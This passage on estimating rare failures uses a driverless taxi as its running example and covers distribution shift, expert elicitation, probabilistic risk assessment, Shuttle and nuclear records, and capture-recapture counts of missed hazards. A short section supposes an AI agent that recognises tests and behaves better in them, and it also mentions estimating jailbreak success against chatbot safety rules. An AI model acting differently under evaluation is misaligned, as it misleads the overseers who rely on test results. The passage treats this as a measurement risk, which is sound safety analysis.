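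The researchers then estimated how often a chatbot's users would get it to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. The estimated failures were rare largely because the researchers multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers, such as one user in 1,000. If the true share is one in 100, the risk is ten times higher.

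SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits overestimation but not underestimation, which is more dangerous. If the estimate is 0.0001, the true probability is probably at least 0.000005, but the guarantee gives no upper bound.

### When tests do not resemble use

All of these estimates assume that the tests resemble real use. According to DNV, the bound from Dietrich and colleagues requires a simulator that represents the real system well enough and an appropriate operating distribution. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and real conditions can make the risk look smaller than it is.

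A change in conditions is called a distribution shift, and some shifts are easy to correct for. If the taxi service extends its hours and encounters low sun on one trip in 100, the engineers can multiply the low-sun weight by ten and reuse the 20,000 runs. The estimate rises to 0.0001. But if the city installs a new type of barrier that the simulator doesn't contain, reweighting can't correct the estimate, because none of the runs include that barrier.

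When failures are rare, a small shift in the conditions a system encounters can greatly change its failure rate. Suppose one trip in 100,000 now involves something new that always causes a collision. Ordinary traffic statistics would barely change, but the failure rate would double from 0.00001 to 0.00002. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. In their password experiment, testing only with the mildest type of request and deploying with the others raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14. Their training method removed most of the error, but only because it had examples of the deployment requests.

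Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they changed the style of attack. Their estimate was off by about 42% when they used correction factors from the old attacks. New labelled examples reduced the error to 3%, but a developer has such examples only after somebody has collected the new attacks.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. The weather doesn't depend on a self-driving taxi's software, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot will try a new approach when the old one fails, so there is no fixed distribution of behaviour to sample from. For variables like this, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonably possible instead of estimating how common it is.

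A language model can also cause the mismatch if it recognizes tests and behaves better in them. Suppose an AI agent deletes data in one real session out of 1,000, but recognizes 99% of tests and never deletes data in the ones it recognizes. The developer would measure a rate of one in 100,000, and running ten million more tests would only give a more precise estimate of that wrong rate. Importance weights would not correct the error either, because they adjust for how often a situation occurs and work only if the model behaves the same way in that situation during tests and real use.

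Using real requests instead of invented ones reduces both problems. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast as requests come in, although the model is already in use by then.

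## Expert probabilities for failures that have never happened

Suppose a driverless taxi company wants to expand into a district with a railway crossing. No train has ever hit one of its taxis, and its simulator contains no trains. The company still has to decide whether its taxis may use the crossing, so it asks people who know the taxis, the trains and the street to estimate the risk.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks the probability estimate for a failure that has never happened into smaller estimates. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, lists the three questions PRA answers: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

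### An event tree for the crossing

An event tree starts from an initiating event, here a taxi stopping on the tracks, and works forward. The tree splits at each safeguard, which either works or fails. (Analysts often use a fault tree to calculate the probability at a split.) In this invented example, taxis stop on the tracks twice a year:

| Taxi drives clear by itself | Remote staff move it in time | Train stops in time | Outcome | Times a year |
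|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Short delay | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| No | Yes | – | Longer delay | 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| No | No | Yes | Train held up | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| No | No | No | Collision | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 |

The tree gives one collision in 50 years. Each probability has to allow for what has already gone wrong. If the taxi is stuck because it has lost its data connection, remote staff can't reach it. Their chance of failure is then 1 instead of 0.2, and if a lost connection is the usual reason for getting stuck, the estimate rises to nearly one collision in ten years.

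The operator has records of how quickly its remote staff respond, but none of how often its taxis stop on railway tracks, because the taxis have never crossed any.

### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

A Delphi panel produces a group estimate but leaves open how much weight each expert's opinion should get. Roger Cooke's "classical model" sets these weights by having the experts answer seed questions alongside the real ones. The seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the organizers know the answers or will learn them later. Cooke and Goossens describe using the seed questions to score the experts, weight their opinions, and check the combined result.

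For the crossing, one seed question might be how many taxis waited more than a minute for remote help last March. Experts typically give three figures for each question: a low one that the truth should fall below 5% of the time, a median, and a high one that the truth should exceed 5% of the time. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score measures how well they do:

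calibration = P(χ² > 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the share of true values that should fall in interval i, and sᵢ is the share that did. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with intervals that contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values, and scores 0.002.

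An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method also measures informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The second expert would have to be more than 400 times as informative as the first to get the same weight. Experts usually differ far less than that in informativeness, so narrow ranges seldom make up for poor calibration.

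Many experts do badly on these tests. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compares ways of combining experts' predictions, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved on the average of their individual medians by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, which an operator can do without seed questions. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds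 and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows a problem with averaging single figures, which is that a few are so extreme that the average may never converge, however many experts take part.

Testing the weights on the same questions used to set them would overstate how well the method works. Eggstaff and colleagues therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, published in *Resources*, presents their results for 62 studies as evidence that performance weights help. Cooke contributed to much of this research. Specialists still disagree about the best way to collect and combine estimates, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

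The evidence is much thinner for rare events. As Colson and Cooke point out, people turn to experts when no other data exist, which makes the experts' accuracy hard to measure. Seed questions need known answers, so they tend to be about ordinary quantities. Like the questions in forecasting tournaments, they reveal little about skill at judging very rare events. Using the weights for the railway crossing assumes that people who are overconfident about waiting times are also overconfident about collisions. The seed questions do not test this assumption, though it is plausible.

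### What happened to the Shuttle estimates

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times, often enough to check some early estimates of its risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

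Experience gave the engineers' figure some support, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for one rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each Shuttle used two. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA's former head of reliability said, "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

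After 30 years of Shuttle flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to recalculate the danger of earlier flights. The table includes figures from this study as reported in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) and by Orr (2015).

| Source | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
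|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 |
| Retrospective figure for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Retrospective figure for Challenger's last flight | 1 in 10 |
| Retrospective figure near the end of the programme | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%, which fits the record as a whole. According to the retrospective study, however, the risk on early flights was about ten times higher than even the engineers estimated. The study's figures come from a model and may be too high, since at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the Shuttle would have had only an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident.

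Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed PRA would have found before that flight, without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times higher than this estimate. Most of the difference came from dangers that engineers had missed or underrated, such as insulating foam hitting the wing, which later destroyed Columbia. In a Shuttle assessment cited by the National Academies, including meteoroids and orbital debris raised the estimated risk from 1 in 131 to 1 in 79.

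Some of the causes that failure estimates omit are human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software and several checks had missed it. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of the optimism in Shuttle assessments on a focus on hardware. They instead score a programme on causes such as poor testing. For one completed rocket programme, their method gave a 4.46% chance of failure, while the actual failure rate was 6.67%. That is fairly close, but it is a single case, and they scored it after the programme had ended.

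Safe flights did little to reduce the risk. Hamlin found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the largest dangers. It then fell in steps, mainly after the accidents.

### Nuclear accidents and a margin for the unknown

The Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA, estimated that an American power reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents occurred within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

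Three accidents are few, but if the prediction had been right for all reactors, the probability of three or more would have been only about 4%. Counting accidents rather than reactors also understates the problem, since three reactors melted down at Fukushima. However, the study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design.

Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Poor control-room instruments contributed to Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl took the kind of actions that analysts did not yet model. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. As with the Shuttle, the estimate was reasonable for the dangers it included but too low for the total risk.

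They propose adding a margin for unknown and underestimated risks, based on how far total risk exceeded known risk in earlier programmes. At first, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz rocket family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which was based on an existing rocket, the two were about equal. With a factor of five, the taxi operator would plan for a collision every ten years instead of every 50. But choosing five instead of three or ten is another expert judgement, and a service that relies on learned software has no close precedent among rockets and reactors.

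### Dark speculation

A margin covers unknown failures without identifying any of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding more of them and estimating what they would cost. It divides catastrophes into three classes: observed, imagined but not yet observed, and never imagined.

One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The organizers add the result to their estimate of total risk, publish it, and start again with a new story, so each round accounts for one more previously unimagined event.

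The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. It does not ask insurers for the probability of the attack, which is usually harder to estimate than the losses when an event has never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues describe losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

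X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i = 1 to N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from each one. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ · ξ. Here are some invented figures for the taxi service:

| Event | Class | Times a year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
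|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collision | Observed | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Train hits a taxi | Imagined | 0.02 | $50 million | $1 million |
| Stopped taxis block an evacuation | Imagined | 0.005 | $400 million | $2 million |

The procedure puts the expected loss at $4 million a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still happen to allow for part of each imagined risk, a share π. Compared with the procedure, this analyst's estimate is too low by

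Σ (1 − π) · λ · ξ

summed over the imagined events. If π is 0.25, the shortfall is $2.25 million. An analyst who ignores the imagined events altogether also gets a misleading idea of how much losses vary. If each kind of event always costs the same, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $0.3 million for ordinary collisions alone and $29 million for all three.

The story writers and the underwriters work separately so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A good story needs enough detail to show how the catastrophe unfolds and where someone could have stopped it, but that detail also makes it more believable. The underwriters didn't write the story, so they are freer to give it a very low frequency. This helps only if they are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where both groups are too anxious, and their inflated estimate could lead a regulator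 to ban something that is safe enough.

Their main result is weaker than it first appears, because they measure the shortfall against the procedure's own estimate, not the true expected loss. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters overestimate both imagined frequencies tenfold. The true expected loss is then $1.3 million a year. The analyst who doesn't speculate estimates $1.75 million, which is much closer than the procedure's $4 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. This is reasonable for discovering dangers, but it doesn't follow that biased speculation improves estimates of their total cost.

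The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although attacks often come in clusters and one failure can set off others. The scenarios also must not overlap, or some losses will be counted twice. An AI system trying to cause harm might deliberately choose a scenario nobody had imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret. They say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it.

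### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of PRA for general-purpose AI. Engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that no event tree includes.

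Their framework therefore starts from a taxonomy of what the system can do, what it knows, what it can access, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors work through the taxonomy to find hazards, then trace the steps by which each could lead to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions, including results from ordinary safety tests, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

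Assessors rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they have too little data for exact figures. A band reflects their uncertainty better than a single number, but the uncertainty grows along a chain of steps. If three steps each have a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Assessors who pick one band for the whole chain have to rely on judgement again.

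### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics say that expert probabilities for unprecedented failures are spurious because they make guesses look like measurements. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilities can, in theory, describe any risk problem, but consider this impractical for systems built on language models.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose keeping taxis off the railway crossing would cost $500,000 a year in longer trips, and a collision would cost $50 million. An operator who compares only expected costs and still uses the crossing is acting as if a collision will happen less than once in 100 years on average. Stating the figure lets others challenge it. Feynman similarly asked why the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers' if engineering judgement was to replace probabilities.

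The reply shows that the operator has to take a position, but it doesn't improve the estimate. The decision depends on which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. If the experts' range is from one collision in ten years to one in 50, the operator should avoid the crossing, and a more precise figure wouldn't change that decision. If the range is from one in ten years to one in 1,000, the estimate doesn't settle the decision, and quoting only "one in 50 years" would hide this.

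### Precautions that need no probability

An operator can also reduce risks that nobody can estimate. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies for doing this, from engineering, medicine and other fields. In a project to reduce false answers from a language model, Gutfraind and a colleague judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. They had already considered or used another 31%.

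A fail-safe rule for the taxi might be to enter the crossing only when there is room on the far side. This would delay the taxi by a few seconds and prevent many stops on the tracks, however often they would otherwise happen. A safety margin could mean treating every train as closer than it appears. For redundancy, the operator could add a second way to reach a stranded taxi that doesn't use the mobile network, so that one outage can't disable both.

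Precautions can give false confidence. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters to a depth of a third of their radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor left. Similarly, if a taxi regularly stops a metre closer to the tracks than its designers intended, those stops are not evidence that it has distance to spare.

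Gutfraind and Bier recommend moving towards probabilities as data become available, because probabilities may show where precautions bring the most benefit for their cost. Without even a rough frequency, the operator can't easily tell how large a margin is worth paying for.

Gradual deployment limits the harm while those data come in. In a year-long trial, ten taxis that each drive 200 miles a day cover 730,000 miles. If a fault causes a crash once in 10 million miles, the trial has a 7% chance of revealing it. A fleet of 4,000 would have such a crash about every 12 days, so the operator needs to expand in stages and be ready to stop at each one.

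## Testing whether the methods find the failures that matter

A driverless taxi operator with time for only one analysis would like to know whether HAZOP, STPA or a premortem finds the most dangers. Nobody has a complete list of the ways the taxi can fail, so the operator can't try all three methods on the same taxi and check each result against such a list.

Waiting to see what goes wrong doesn't settle the question either, because nobody observes the failures that engineers prevent. In principle, researchers could compare how often catastrophic failures happen at companies that use a method and at companies that don't. Suppose a company without the method has one such failure every ten years on average, and the method halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470 company-years of data in each group, such as 47 companies observed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the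 improvement, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates.

Researchers can test a method more quickly by giving analysts a design as it stood before a past accident and seeing whether they find the cause. But analysts who have heard of the Cruise accident will look straight at the pull-over command. Even if they haven't, hindsight can still bias the test, because the researchers chose the system knowing it had failed, and they decide afterwards whether an entry such as "taxi moves when it should stay still" counts as finding the cause.

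A method can also do well by one measure and badly by another. Suppose that 100 possible failures of the taxi matter, and that two teams analyse it:

| Measure | Team A, with 400 entries | Team B, with 60 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50 of the 100 | 40 of the 100 |
| False alarms | 350 entries | 20 entries |
| Agreement between teams | 25 of the 100 are on both lists | 25 of the 100 are on both lists |
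| Effect on design | Engineers fix 10 | Engineers fix 30 |

Team A found more, but its engineers spent their time checking entries that didn't matter. Most studies cover only one or two of these measures, and hardly any track whether the results change the design.

### Three methods and 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system (TCAS). Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. Each session had two hours of training and up to two hours of analysis, after which the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

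| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but produced the most requirements for the time spent, about 10% more per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. Prior experience does not explain its lead, since the few students who already knew any of the methods knew fault trees or FMEA. The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but each method had only three sessions, and a list agreed on by seven students counts as only one result.

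Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of everything there is to find, but here it means the share of everything the three methods produced. The averages add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. They also report no check on whether a requirement addressed a real danger, so a false alarm would have improved a method's score. The measure also put fault trees at a disadvantage, because each tree starts from a single unwanted event and naturally produces a shorter list.

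### Comparisons on nuclear control systems

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared six approaches to analysing digital control systems in nuclear plants. In a meeting transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), project manager Ray Torok told advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that EPRI did this because its members had found the traditional methods less effective than they wanted on digital equipment. Torok also said that teams that start from individual components raise false alarms, because they examine many failures that have no bearing on safety. He guessed that starting from the accidents instead might shrink a 1,000-page failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to 100 pages.

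EPRI concluded that analysts had to combine several methods because none was sufficient alone, according to NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015). Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, list the criteria used in the EPRI-sponsored work, such as whether a method identifies failure modes peculiar to digital equipment and can rank risks. Fault trees and STPA each did well, but neither met all the criteria. This kind of comparison shows what a method is designed to do, but not how many real failures a team using it would find.

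Williams and Clark, of Sandia National Laboratories, then added unsafe commands from STPA to fault trees. For an imaginary plant's main feedwater system, this raised the number of minimal cut sets from 36 to 256. Their paper *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* reports a similar result for a laboratory rig that pumps water through a tank. Only 12 of the rig's 176 cut sets consisted entirely of ordinary hardware failures. The combined tree also showed that either a control screen or a network switch could drain the tank on its own.

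The second finding is more useful than the first because it identifies the two devices engineers should protect. The rise from 36 to 256 mainly shows how much more there is to check. Williams and Clark added the unsafe commands to the trees without working out what might cause each one, so some of the new cut sets may be impossible in practice.

### The regulator's own trial

The NRC later had its own staff try STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on 11 sessions attended by 59 people, from summer hires to engineers with over 20 years of experience. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams using other methods had overlooked flaws in these systems, and the flaws had led to real incidents, but the groups did not know this.

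Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. Keeping the flaws secret removed the most obvious form of hindsight. The trial is good evidence that people with a few days of training can use STPA to find problems that professionals missed.

The trial is much weaker evidence that STPA is better than the other methods. The organizers chose systems whose flaws the older methods had missed, which biased the comparison against those methods. A new analysis with any method might have found some of the same flaws. The trial had no second set of groups using HAZOP on the same systems, so it can't show how much of the success was due to STPA. Thomas also doesn't report how many known flaws each group missed or how many false alarms it raised.

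The staff saw benefits in STPA but had reservations. If a company claimed that its STPA had identified every significant hazard, the NRC would have no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent. The staff also said they did not understand well what makes one STPA better than another.

These results are more modest than the claim in the STPA handbook, where Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They cite presentations at STPA workshops as evidence. In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA took longer than either alternative. If Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted each shared requirement once, the STPA groups found none of the requirements that the other methods produced. If they counted shared requirements more than once, their totals can't be used to test the claim.

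Most of these studies also involved people with a stake in STPA. Thomas wrote the NRC report and co-wrote the handbook. The report cites EPRI's comparison as research independent of STPA's developers, but the 2013 transcript lists John Thomas among EPRI's representatives. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published an STPA-based approach to software safety with Leveson in the same year as their experiment. These connections don't make the findings wrong, but a favourable result from a team without them would be more convincing.

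### Two hospital teams with the same task

If two competent teams use the same method on the same system and produce different lists of possible failures, at least one list is incomplete. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in one English trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the same five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their risk priority numbers also differed so much that they would have fixed different problems first.

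The teams' disagreement is a serious weakness for ranking failures, because the hospital's priorities would depend on who was on the team. But it helps with finding them, since each team listed 50 failures and together they listed 83 different ones. An operator who can afford two small teams may therefore find more failures by keeping them apart until both have finished.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists with incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. In the other two, someone had prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug.

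This test was easy in one respect, because the incidents had happened before the teams met and the members could have known about them. But 22 incidents is a small sample, and reports include only what staff notice and choose to write down. An FMEA that misses common lapses could also still be good at finding rare disasters, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

The teams rated the severity of most of the matching failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, while the people who reported the incidents recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst effects. That can be the right assumption for rare failures. A taxi that stops in a freeway lane may cause only a delay the first 50 times, but those 50 reports would not show that the hazard is minor.

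### A test for anticipatory thinking

Experiments on premortems have mostly counted the reasons participants gave or measured their confidence, and studies of language models have mostly compared the models' answers with an expert's. Geden and colleagues instead tried to measure how good a person is at anticipatory thinking, whatever method they use.

The participants were 210 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They had ten minutes on each of two topics: how smart-home technology will affect older adults in ten years, and how much leisure time people will have by then and how they will use it. Participants listed things that might happen, each paired with the impact it would have, and averaged about 24 pairs per topic.

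Three trained raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on uniqueness, specificity and remoteness. Remoteness means how creative the link is between the event and its impact. The fourth rating, diversity, is the number of categories, such as health, cost or law, that a person's answers cover. Only each person's two best answers count toward the first three ratings, so that nobody loses points for also writing down ordinary ideas.

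The raters mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The overall score correlated at 0.53 with tests of divergent thinking, such as finding unusual uses for an object, and at 0.39 with a test of verbal reasoning. It was unrelated to loneliness and well-being, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected people who enjoy demanding thought to score higher, but found no significant relationship.

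So the test measures something fairly consistent that is related to both creativity and reasoning. We don't yet know whether people who score well find more real failures. The participants were not professional analysts, the topics required no expertise, and ten minutes is much less time than a hazard analysis takes. None of the four ratings measures whether the event could actually happen. A nurse who wrote "someone forgets a dose" would get a low score for uniqueness, although this was the failure that both hospital teams missed.

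Geden and colleagues suggest comparing analysts' scores with their job performance. A taxi operator could check the scores more directly by planting faults in a copy of the design, for example by deleting the requirement to slow down when processing falls behind. If engineers with high scores found more of the planted faults, the scores would be useful for choosing a team. The exercise could also compare methods, because the organizers would know every planted fault. But the planted faults would cover only failures that the organizers could imagine.

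### When experts can judge the results

Researchers usually ask experts to decide which listed dangers are real. In several of the language-model studies, as in most hazard reviews, expert judgment is the only available way to check an answer.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several fields on when such judgements deserve trust. They conclude that experts' judgements plausibly deserve special weight, but only on local causal mechanisms that people understand well. For example, a brake engineer can work out how much distance a taxi needs to stop on a wet road, but has no special knowledge of how often trucks carry traffic lights.

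People develop expertise through practice with clear feedback, but nobody who estimates a one-in-a-million risk finds out whether the estimate was right. Even good data may help less than one would expect. In one experiment that Rae and Alexander cite, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging the kind of mortality risks they handled at work. Experts can also give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. A review of eight other studies found that they had all compared experts' risk estimates with other people's, but none had measured whether the experts' estimates were accurate.

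An expert panel is therefore most useful for rejecting false alarms whose mechanism cannot work, such as a taxi that speeds up when its motor has no power. It is less reliable when it rejects an entry because "that would never happen", which is a judgement about frequency. The Cruise staff who called a scenario an "insane hypothetical" were also judging frequency.

Rae and Alexander also recommend simple methods for combining several experts' estimates, because they found no evidence that more complicated processing works better. Averaging helps when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. If two experts estimate 10 and 30 incidents a year and the truth is 18, their average of 20 is off by 2, while the individual estimates are off by 8 and 12. If all the estimates are too low, the average is too. Cooke's later finding about extreme estimates is another reason to be cautious with plain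 averages.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Ecologists use the same approach, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the driverless taxi and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 must be half of 60:

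estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a reasonable range for the total is roughly 50 to 70. For the hospital teams, the same formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. They listed 83, so about 64 would remain unfound, and each team would have found only about a third of the total.

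The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both assumptions. Suppose the taxi has another 40 hazards that neither team could have found, perhaps because only a roadworks contractor would know about them. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but 50 hazards would remain unfound instead of 10. The hospital teams had at least one such blind spot, the omitted doses.

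The estimate can be far too low even if every hazard has some chance of being found. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 25 obvious hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of 75 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 27.5 hazards, and 16.75 are found by both, so the estimate is about 45 when the true total is 100. The obvious hazards create most of the overlap, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are. Rare failures are likely to be among the obscure hazards.

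Someone also has to decide which entries match. One team's "taxi blocks an ambulance" may or may not be the same failure as the other's "taxi stops in a narrow street". If a stricter judge accepts 15 matches instead of 20, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

Teams with different backgrounds and methods share fewer blind spots. But if one team uses STPA to examine commands and the other uses FMEA to examine components, their findings may overlap little for that reason alone, which would make the estimate too high. If their findings don't overlap, the formula divides by zero. When two teams are similar, a large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is not a good reason to stop.

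### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Once the taxis are in service, their failure records allow another estimate. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose the operator has recorded 400 failures and sorted them by kind, and 60 of the kinds have occurred only once. Then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ 60 / 400 = 15%

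To see why, we can remove one of the 400 records at random and treat it as the next failure. It will look new only if no other record is of the same kind, which is true of 60 records.

The operator can do this without a list of possible failures, and can use the result to check a hazard analysis presented as nearly complete. But the 15% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds are. They could be rattling doors or fatal crashes. It also doesn't show how many kinds remain, because the 15% could come from ten fairly common kinds or from 10,000 very rare ones.

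The method assumes that the next failure comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If the operator retrains the vision software or starts serving another city, the old records may be of little use for predicting later failures. Repairs also change the conditions. If engineers fixed every known kind of failure perfectly, all further failures would be of new kinds, so the true share of new kinds would rise from 15% to 100% even though the taxis had become safer.

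Failures that share a cause also distort the estimate. If the city installs a new type of barrier and the fleet misreads it 200 times in a week, the estimate falls to about 10% (61 − 1 = 60 one-off kinds among 600 failures), although the operator has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. Counting all 200 misreadings as a single event avoids this. The operator can also restart the count with each software release, but a release with only 40 recorded failures gives a very rough estimate, since three more or three fewer one-off kinds would change it by 7.5 percentage points.

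## From imagined failure to design, safety case and monitoring

Finding a possible failure makes a driverless taxi safer only when somebody changes the design, the staffing or the operating rules in response. Engineers track this work in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its causes, how bad it could be, who is responsible for it and what that person has done about it.

### One power cut in the hazard log

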